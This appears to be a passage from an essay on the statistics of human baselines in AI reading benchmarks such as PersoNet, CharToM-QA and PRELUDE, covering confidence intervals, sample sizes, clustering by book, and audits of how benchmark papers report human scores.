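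The close agreement between the gaps for PersoNet's two novels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Even if the true gaps were identical, the measured gaps would differ by more than seven points about half the time.

In some papers, the ± measures something other than the uncertainty from having few questions. The PRELUDE paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the human-study subset as 68.7 ± 0.9, where the 0.9 is apparently the variation across three runs on the same 100 questions. The standard error from having only 100 questions is about 4.6 points, five times as large. The human score in the same table is 82 ± 3.9, which matches the standard error for 100 questions, so the ± probably means different things for the two scores. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that most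 error bars in AI evaluation lack a clear label, and argues that standard errors encourage overconfident conclusions because one standard error on either side covers the true value only about two thirds of the time.

### How many questions a study needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that an evaluation needs. For two independent groups, one answer per question and the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it becomes:

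n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

Near 50% accuracy, detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power at the 5% significance level requires about 400 questions per group (7.85 × 0.5 / 0.01). Detecting a gap half that size requires four times as many.

| Questions per group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 150 | 16 points |
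| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

With 150 questions per group, as in CharToM-QA, a true gap of 10 points would reach statistical significance only about 41% of the time. The measured gap would have to be at least 11 points to be significant, so significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true gap.

For the same number of answers, adding questions makes a score more precise than asking several people each question. Miller considers the equivalent case of a model that answers each question several times, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the score (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. If people behave similarly, five people answering each of 150 questions would give a score as precise as one person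 answering each of about 320, but would take 750 answers instead of 320. Several answers per question still help find bad gold labels, but a builder who mainly wants to measure the gap precisely would do better to spend the money on more questions.

### Scores near 100%

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual formula for a confidence interval when there are many questions, but the interval is unreliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

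The problem is easiest to see at the top of the scale, where human ceilings often are. *NovelQA*'s 97 out of 100 gives an interval from 93.7% to 100.3%, which is impossible. A reader who got all 20 questions on a novel right would have an interval of zero width, as though 20 questions had proved that the reader never makes mistakes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

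It gives 91.5% to 99.0% for *NovelQA* and 84% to 100% for the perfect reader.

They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then update on the answers. This approach gives the probability that one group is really better than another. For CharToM-QA's readers and DeepSeek-R1 with the short excerpt, that probability is about 82%, which is more useful than "not significant". It also works for F1, where the usual formula doesn't apply because F1 isn't a simple average of right and wrong answers.

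For mid-range scores and samples of about 150, the choice of interval formula hardly matters. A better method for differences, which Bowyer and colleagues credit to Newcombe, puts PersoNet's gap between 14.6 and 35.4 points instead of 14.9 and 36.0. Assuming that the questions are independent affects the interval much more.

### Many questions about few books

PersoNet's 160 questions come from two novels. If one of the novels has unusually transparent characters, people will do better on all 80 or so of its questions, and asking more of them won't correct the error. Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a score:

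design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

In this formula, n is the number of questions per book and ρ is the correlation between the scores on two questions about the same book. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information.

At an average accuracy of 50%, an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.05 means that true accuracy varies between books with a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 80 questions per book, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.05, or 4.95, so even this small correlation reduces PersoNet's 160 questions to the equivalent of about 32 independent ones.

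Nobody has published ρ for novels, but Miller compares standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without a correction for clustering. Squaring the ratio of the corrected to the uncorrected error gives the design effect, from which one can estimate ρ, though only roughly, because the clusters vary in size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Estimated ρ |
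|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MGSM (each question in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

Questions spread over a whole novel probably have less in common than questions about one paragraph, so 0.05 is a plausible guess. The next table shows how much the result depends on this value.

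| ρ | PersoNet: equivalent questions | PersoNet: interval for the gap | CharToM-QA: equivalent questions | CharToM-QA: interval for the gap, extended excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 15 to 36 | 150 | 2 to 24 |
| 0.01 | 89 | 11 to 40 | 116 | 1 to 26 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 2 to 49 | 61 | −4 to 31 |
| 0.10 | 18 | −6 to 57 | 38 | −9 to 35 |

These wider intervals may overstate the uncertainty in the gap. An easy novel raises the scores of both readers and non-readers, so its effect largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Variation between books makes the gap less certain only to the extent that having read the book helps more with some books than with others. It may help less when the plot is well known, for instance, because non-readers already know some of it. The relevant ρ is therefore the correlation between the reader/non-reader differences on two questions about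 the same book, which could well be smaller than the correlation between scores.

So few books can't show how much clustering by book affects the standard error. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors estimates this effect from how far the books' scores differ from the average. PersoNet's readers happened to score similarly on the two novels, 70% and 66%, so the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, less than half of the 3.7 points for independent questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the usual intervals nor the clustered ones were reliable in small samples. A Bayesian model that included differences between clusters did well, but with two books its result would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

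Adding questions about the same books soon becomes pointless, because the equivalent number of independent questions cannot exceed the number of books divided by ρ. For two books and a ρ of 0.05, the limit is 40. If PersoNet's 160 questions had covered all 16 novels in its development and test sets, they would have been equivalent to about 110 independent questions, but this would have required finding readers for 16 novels instead of two.

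### Few annotators

One person's answers are also correlated, because they all depend on that person's ability, memory and mood. CharToM-QA's eight participants each gave about 19 answers as readers. If the correlation between one person's answers is also 0.05, the design effect is about 1.9, in addition to the effect of the books. The crossover removes differences in general ability from the gap, but not differences in how much each person remembers.

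Nobody can make this correction for PersoNet because its number of annotators is unknown. If it had only one reader and one non-reader, adding questions would make the comparison between those two people more precise, but not the comparison between readers and non-readers in general.

### What pairing by question gains

The intervals so far treat the two groups as if they had answered unrelated sets of questions. In both studies they answered the same ones, which usually makes the gap more precise. If a question is badly worded, both groups tend to miss it, and it drops out of the comparison. Miller's formula for the paired standard error subtracts this shared part:

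√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

For CharToM-QA's extended excerpt, readers got 93 of the 150 questions right and non-readers got 73. The paper gives only these totals, so we don't know how many questions both groups got right. If both got the same 63 right, with 30 more right only for readers and 10 only for non-readers, the correlation between the groups' results would be about 0.5, and the interval for the 13.3-point gap would narrow from 2–24 points to 5–21.

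The correlation between readers and non-readers may well be lower than this. The same questions are often hard for two language models, but a question that depends on chapter 3 is hard for non-readers and easy for readers. The more a benchmark's questions depend on having read the book, the less pairing may help. Publishing each group's answer to each question would let anyone calculate the correlation, and the file would be very small.

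Pairing also affects how large a benchmark should be. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 but sets the variance of the differences at 1/9. At that correlation, Miller's formula gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730.

### Scores from different sets of questions

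The introduction to the PersoNet paper says that people who know the story can achieve more than 70%, while the best model gets about 45%. These numbers come from different questions, so the implied lead of at least 25 points is not a like-for-like comparison. The 45% is close to the models' average on the full English sets. Readers scored 67.9% on the English questions they answered, so "more than 70%" must refer either to the unambiguous questions or to the Chinese version. The table compares scores on the same questions, with the Chinese results for the two novels combined.

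| Questions | Readers | Best model | Readers' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all in the human study | 67.9% | 48.8% | 19.2 |
| English, unambiguous only | 73.5% | 49.6% | 23.9 |
| Chinese, all in the human study | 71.3% | 52.5% | 18.8 |

Readers are clearly ahead in every row, but by less than the introduction implies. The middle row slightly overstates their lead because its 49.6% belongs to the model that did best on the development set. LLaMA, which Yu and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, scored 52.6% on the unambiguous questions, which reduces the lead to about 21 points. These scores may not cover exactly the same questions. The percentages fit totals of 117 questions for readers, 119 for the model that scored 49.6% and 114 for LLaMA, and the paper doesn't explain why the totals differ.

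Comparing scores from different question sets can also reverse the ranking of models. PersoNet's main table lists LLaMA's 49.3% on the subset from the test novel next to 45.9% for the strongest smaller model on the full test set. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned language models do slightly better than their own smaller models. On the questions from the human study, LLaMA scored 48.4% and the best smaller model 48.8%. LLaMA also had a small advantage, because its training settings were chosen based on its accuracy on the development half of those questions.

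### Checking whether the subset is typical

An easy way to check a human-study subset is to run models on both the subset and the full set. If most of them score about the same on both, the subset is probably about as hard as the rest. Yu and colleagues published both sets of scores for PRELUDE. The table shows macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) for models that answered without the book.

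| Model | Full set, 795 items | Human-study subset, 100 items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 64.3 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8 | 63.4 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 65.0 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 58.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.3 | 57.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 53.8 | +0.3 |
| o3-mini | 53.5 | 50.0 | −3.5 |

The average model score changes by only 0.3 points between PRELUDE's full benchmark and its subset, and by −0.9 points for the same models with retrieved passages. The subset therefore seems about as hard as the full benchmark, and the human score of 82% is a reasonable estimate for the full benchmark, apart from sampling error.

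The subset is less suitable for ranking models. A random sample of 100 items would typically shift a score by four or five points, so changes like those for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are unsurprising, but they are large enough to change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek-R1 by 3.8 points on the full set but trails it by 0.7 on the subset.

CharToM-QA's human-study subset looks less typical of the full benchmark. GPT-4o's published Chinese scores, averaged across the four question types and weighted by the number of questions in each, are 51.9% on the full benchmark with the short excerpt and 53.2% with the extended one. On the subset, it scored 47.3% and 42.0%. The 11-point difference with the extended excerpt is about three times the standard error for a random sample of 150 questions. However, the subset covers only five of the 20 novels, and if results for questions from the same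 novel had a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the difference would be just within the usual margin of error.

The readers' lead over GPT-4o is therefore uncertain. With the extended excerpt, they lead by 20 points on the subset, which is the fair comparison for those questions. The lead is only 9 points if the readers' 62.0% is compared with GPT-4o's 53.2% on the full benchmark. If the subset is also harder for people, readers would score higher on the full set and their lead there would be closer to 20 points. If the subset happens to contain questions that GPT-4o in particular gets wrong, the lead would be closer to 9. Running several other models on both sets, as in the PRELUDE paper, would help distinguish these cases.

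### Votes, best scores and second attempts

Some human scores are higher than a typical person would get in one attempt. QuALITY's 93.5%, for example, comes from a majority vote of three people, so a fair comparison would use the majority vote of three answers from the model.

Reporting the best annotator's score is worse, because that score is largely luck when each person answers few questions. Suppose eight people are equally good and each has a 60% chance of getting any question right. If each answers 19 questions, the best score among them will average about 75%. Treating that score as the ceiling would overstate it by 15 points.

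In *NovelQA*, students scored 90 when they answered in their own words, then 97 when they answered the same questions as multiple choice. The format probably accounts for some of the rise, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and guessing among four options should turn two or three of every ten misses into correct answers. But the students were also thinking about each question for the second time. Giving half of them the multiple-choice version first would help isolate the effect of the format.

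The choice of novels may have raised both scores. *NovelQA* used books that more than one annotator had read, which it could do because most of the students attended the same university and shared courses. They probably knew novels they had studied together unusually well. With about 20 questions on each of the five novels and a ρ of 0.05, the 100 questions give about as much information as 51 independent ones, and the interval for the 97% widens to 88–99%. GPT-4's 71.8% on the full set is far below that range, so these problems don't change the conclusion that readers were well ahead in 2024, but they would matter for a current model that scored 93%, which is inside the range.

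In CharToM-QA, the longer excerpt gave human readers, but not models, a second attempt, so some of the readers' improvement may come from thinking again. The short excerpt therefore gives a cleaner comparison. With it, the readers led DeepSeek-R1 by 5.3 points, though that gap is uncertain.

### People tested in one language and models in another

CharToM-QA's participants were native Chinese speakers who answered in Chinese, but the paper reports model scores in both Chinese and English. With the short excerpt, GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 45.6% across all questions in English and 39.0% in Chinese, a difference of 6.6 points. For GPT-4o, the difference is 2.6 points. Comparing the participants with the models' English scores would therefore understate the human lead, and by more for some models than for others.

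In PersoNet, a mismatch would have the opposite effect. Readers scored about three points higher in Chinese than in English, and a basic version of BERT, an older language model, scored about five points higher. Comparing the readers' 71% in Chinese with a model's 45% in English would overstate people's advantage, because part of the gap comes from translation.

### Comparing like with like

A sound comparison tests humans and models on the same questions in the same language, with the same input and scoring rule, and reports an uncertainty interval for the difference between their scores.

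PersoNet's non-readers saw at most 480 tokens of the novel, while the best model was apparently the version whose input could also include earlier snippets about the same character, up to 1,600 tokens in total. If so, the finding that non-readers do about as well as the best model comes from comparing uninformed people with a partly informed model.

The scoring rule can change the result as much as the choice of questions. On PRELUDE's subset, human readers lead Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.3 points in accuracy but by 17.4 in macro F1. Gemini was much better at recognising contradictory back-stories than consistent ones, and macro F1 penalises that imbalance more heavily. Either metric is legitimate, but comparing human accuracy with a model's F1 would be meaningless. The interval for the accuracy gap runs from about 2 to 25 points.

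For CharToM-QA, a sentence meeting these conditions would be "On the same 150 questions in Chinese, with the same short excerpt and one attempt each, people who had read the novels scored 5.3 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 (95% interval −6 to 17, assuming independent questions)." This is less impressive than saying readers greatly outperform models, but a later study could check it.

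## What audits found about the reporting of human baselines

Readers can check a human score only if they know who answered the questions, what those people saw and how long they had. Several research teams have searched benchmark papers for these details and found many of them missing. Most of the baselines they audited used a single group of people. A paper that compares two groups needs to report the same details for both and explain how the groups differ.

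### Human scores without a number of participants

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduce benchmarks on answering questions about images. The sample came from the January 2026 version of VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that process both images and text. GPT-4o located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the original paper.

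| What the papers contain | Papers out of 101 |
|---|---|
| No human baseline | 52 |
| A human baseline | 49 |
| A numerical human score | 47 |
| A human score but no number of participants | 28 |
| A time limit for the participants | 1 |
| The screen resolution | 1 |

In more than half of the papers that give a numerical human score, readers can't tell how many people produced it or who they were. Kang and colleagues point out that the missing details make the studies impossible to reconstruct but don't show that they were careless.

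Human baselines were rarer in the review by Bean and colleagues, who found them in about a third of 445 benchmarks. The two samples differ, since Bean's team took papers from leading conferences and Kang's team took benchmarks that a toolkit already supported. Only 16.0% of the papers Bean's team reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52 across all questions).

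Reuel and colleagues' scoring guide for benchmarks is lenient about unexplained human scores. It awards 15 points for a score if the benchmark's builders explain how they obtained it, and 10 if they don't.

### How much the missing details can matter

Kang and colleagues also measured how much testing conditions change human scores. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and reduced each to two answer options. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after it. A separate group answered 192 of the questions with their original two to five options. The table shows the accuracy of participants tested online.

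| Viewing condition | 960 questions, two options | 192 questions, two options | 192 questions, original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse, question afterwards | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| Glimpse, question first | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Unlimited time, question afterwards | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

On the full set, the best and worst conditions differ by 14 points, slightly more than CharToM-QA's gap between readers and non-readers with the extended excerpt. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and took their time.

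Restoring the original options lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 points, mostly because guessing became harder. Under the simple model of guessing, people in the best condition knew the answers to about 47% of the 192 questions when given two options and 44% when given the original ones. In the worst condition, the figures were 18% and 21%. A paper that omits the number of options can therefore mislead readers badly, but readers who know the number can correct for most of the effect.

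A restriction on what people can see is harder to correct afterwards. The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. Participants in the new study reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even though they had only two options to choose from. This is probably because they couldn't zoom in, and some details were too small to make out on their screens.

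The low scores of QuALITY's timed readers show that time can matter at least as much for text as it does in tests that allow only an 80-millisecond glimpse, though nobody has tested readers of novels under such an extreme limit.

### Different people behind the same leaderboard

Earlier criticism focused on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks whose public ranking lists a human score beside the models. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that papers behind these scores variously left out the number of participants, how researchers recruited them, how much their scores varied and exactly what they had to do. They gave examples rather than a systematic count.

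Cowley and colleagues propose that comparisons between humans and machines should account for differences in their abilities, give both the same trials, and follow good practice in psychology. In their demonstration, people had to recognise new kinds of object after seeing one example. The objects were computer-generated shapes, so that no participant could draw on past experience. This is a convenient way to guarantee that participants have no relevant background, and a story written for the experiment would do the same for a reading test.

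*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed how researchers had produced each of SuperGLUE's human scores. For one task, people answered 500 of 3,000 test questions, and for another only 100, or about 3% of the test set. Some scores are majority votes and one is an average over individuals. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some papers don't mention it.

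The participants were also screened very differently. For six of the tasks, *SuperGLUE* (2019) admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in training, then took the majority vote of five. The score for RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, came from *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), which required only 65% in training. Workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones, so this requirement excluded few people.

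Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have reduced some scores, particularly on ReCoRD, which paid $3.60 an hour. This is plausible, but models also beat people on BoolQ, where workers earned $23.75. The tasks differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much pay matters.

### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has two levels of requirements for human baselines.

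| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment, including likely sources of bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, and differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and time actually spent on a typical question |
| No human baseline | A reason, and another point of comparison | Details supporting the reason, and a justification of the alternative |

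McCaslin and colleagues worry that poorly motivated experts would score too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a two-group baseline, low motivation makes the gap too small if it affects the readers and too large if it affects the non-readers.

Three members of the STREAM team later applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports that AI companies published with new models in spring 2025 (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). For most benchmarks, two of the researchers rated the reports independently, and then all three settled disagreements. The companies could then object.

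OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. These counts cover all of the standard's criteria, not just those on human baselines, and reporting may have changed since.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for its six tests and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They note that one comparison is uneven, because the experts on a virology test had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. This change in format can affect scores substantially. For example, o3 scored 59% on an early version of the easier format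 and 44% on the harder one. A human score taken from another paper is useful only if that paper explains the task well enough for readers to notice such a mismatch.

### What a two-group baseline needs to report

Declerck and colleagues found that papers often omit annotators' backgrounds. When a baseline compares people who have and haven't read a book, background is the variable being tested, so "had read the book" is too vague. The paper should report how recently each participant finished the book, whether the non-readers knew a film or summary, and how both groups did on a plot quiz. It should also report whether participants belonged to the research team. PersoNet's study used team members, which Cowley and colleagues advise against.

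*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark on designing research experiments, shows how to document familiarity with a field. It paid 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before they started the benchmark tasks. The reviews record what each person had learned. A benchmark about novels could get a similar record by asking readers for a plot summary.

Image benchmarks rarely describe how the images were displayed, so builders of text benchmarks should state how long the snippet was, whether the question came first, and whether anyone could reopen the book. *SciPredict* (2026) has an unusually clear design. Experts predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, then answer the same questions again after receiving a prepared set of background information. Others can inspect that text, although the second score also benefits from a second attempt.

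Without the number of questions per book and per person, readers can't allow for the correlation between answers about the same book or from the same person. The 28 image papers that don't report the number of participants have this problem, and so does PersoNet. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark on understanding sound, reports the per-person figures. Its 24 participants each answered 100 of 640 questions, and each question received two to five answers. Models answered the same 640 questions.

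Only one of the 49 image papers with a human baseline gives a time limit. Access to tools now matters at least as much, because a person with a chatbot may no longer be uninformed about the subject. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on building AI agents, participants had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. That is reasonable for a software task, but in a test on *The Count of Monte Cristo*, someone who hasn't read the novel could ask the same assistant why Dantès went to prison. Benchmark builders should say whether they allowed AI tools and how they enforced any ban.

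SuperGLUE's human scores mix averages and majority votes, which would be especially harmful in a study that scored its two groups by different rules. Suppose people who have read a book are each right 70% of the time and people who haven't are right 45% of the time. If the readers are scored by a majority vote of three people with independent errors, their score rises to 78% and the gap grows from 25 points to 33, though no one knows more about the book. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task, which would make a gap depend on the size of each group. Benchmark builders should also state how they treated blank answers.

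Cowley and colleagues found that papers often omit how much participants varied. Declerck and colleagues ask for every individual answer, so that others can recalculate the score by another rule. For a two-group baseline, these answers also show which questions non-readers can answer. Benchmark builders who want to keep the questions secret can replace each question, book and person with a code and publish only whether each answer was right or wrong.

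A statement covering all of this can be short. Here is an invented one:

> Twelve adults from outside the research team answered 240 questions about six novels, 40 per novel, drawn at random from a benchmark of 2,000. Each person had finished three of the novels in the past year and did not know the other three in any form. On a quiz of five open questions per novel, they got at least four right for novels they had read and at most one for the others. One reader and one non-reader answered each benchmark question, and everyone gave 20 answers in each role. They read the question first, then one page of the novel, and could not use the book, the internet or AI tools. They had five minutes per question and took two on average. Blank answers counted as errors. A public file contains all 480 answers.

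### Whether benchmark teams can afford this

The usual objection to rigorous baselines is that they cost more than most teams can pay. Cowley and colleagues accept that funding limits what researchers can do, and some tasks are clearly expensive to baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, in their study of software tasks, and still had to estimate the times for 21 of 169 tasks. In a later version of the task collection, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer.

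*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates that a person would need about an hour to solve five problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and would cost about $50 to hire. At that rate, 2,529 hours would cost roughly $126,000. Specialists can cost much more. In a hypothetical example in STREAM, 15 biology experts each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses.

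These figures are a good reason to use a small baseline, or sometimes none, but not to leave a baseline undocumented. A team that has tested people already knows how many there were and how long they had, and can report this in a paragraph at almost no extra expense. STREAM also accepts cost as a reason for having no human baseline, as long as the developers explain it, ideally with a rough estimate.

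Reading tests are also much cheaper than tests of rare expertise. Kang and colleagues paid their online participants $14 an hour and rejected sessions longer than 140 minutes, so they paid the 100 people in their main online analysis at most about $3,300 in total. If everyone in the invented statement above took the full five minutes per question, the 480 answers would take 40 hours and cost $950 at SuperGLUE's rate of $23.75 an hour. With 240 questions per group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points, if the answers are independent.

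Finding twelve people who have already read the right novels is harder. The benchmark's builders could instead pay twelve people to read them. At seven hours per novel, three novels each would take 252 hours and cost about $6,000. The builders could then also assign the novels at random. A large laboratory can easily afford this, but a doctoral student may not be able to.

A team that can't afford to test people who have read the novel can still test people who haven't. Non-readers are easy to find for a little-known novel and need only minutes per question. If they answer most questions correctly, the team learns, before paying any readers, that those questions can be answered without the book. If they score near chance, the questions may require the book or may be bad, and only testing readers can show which.
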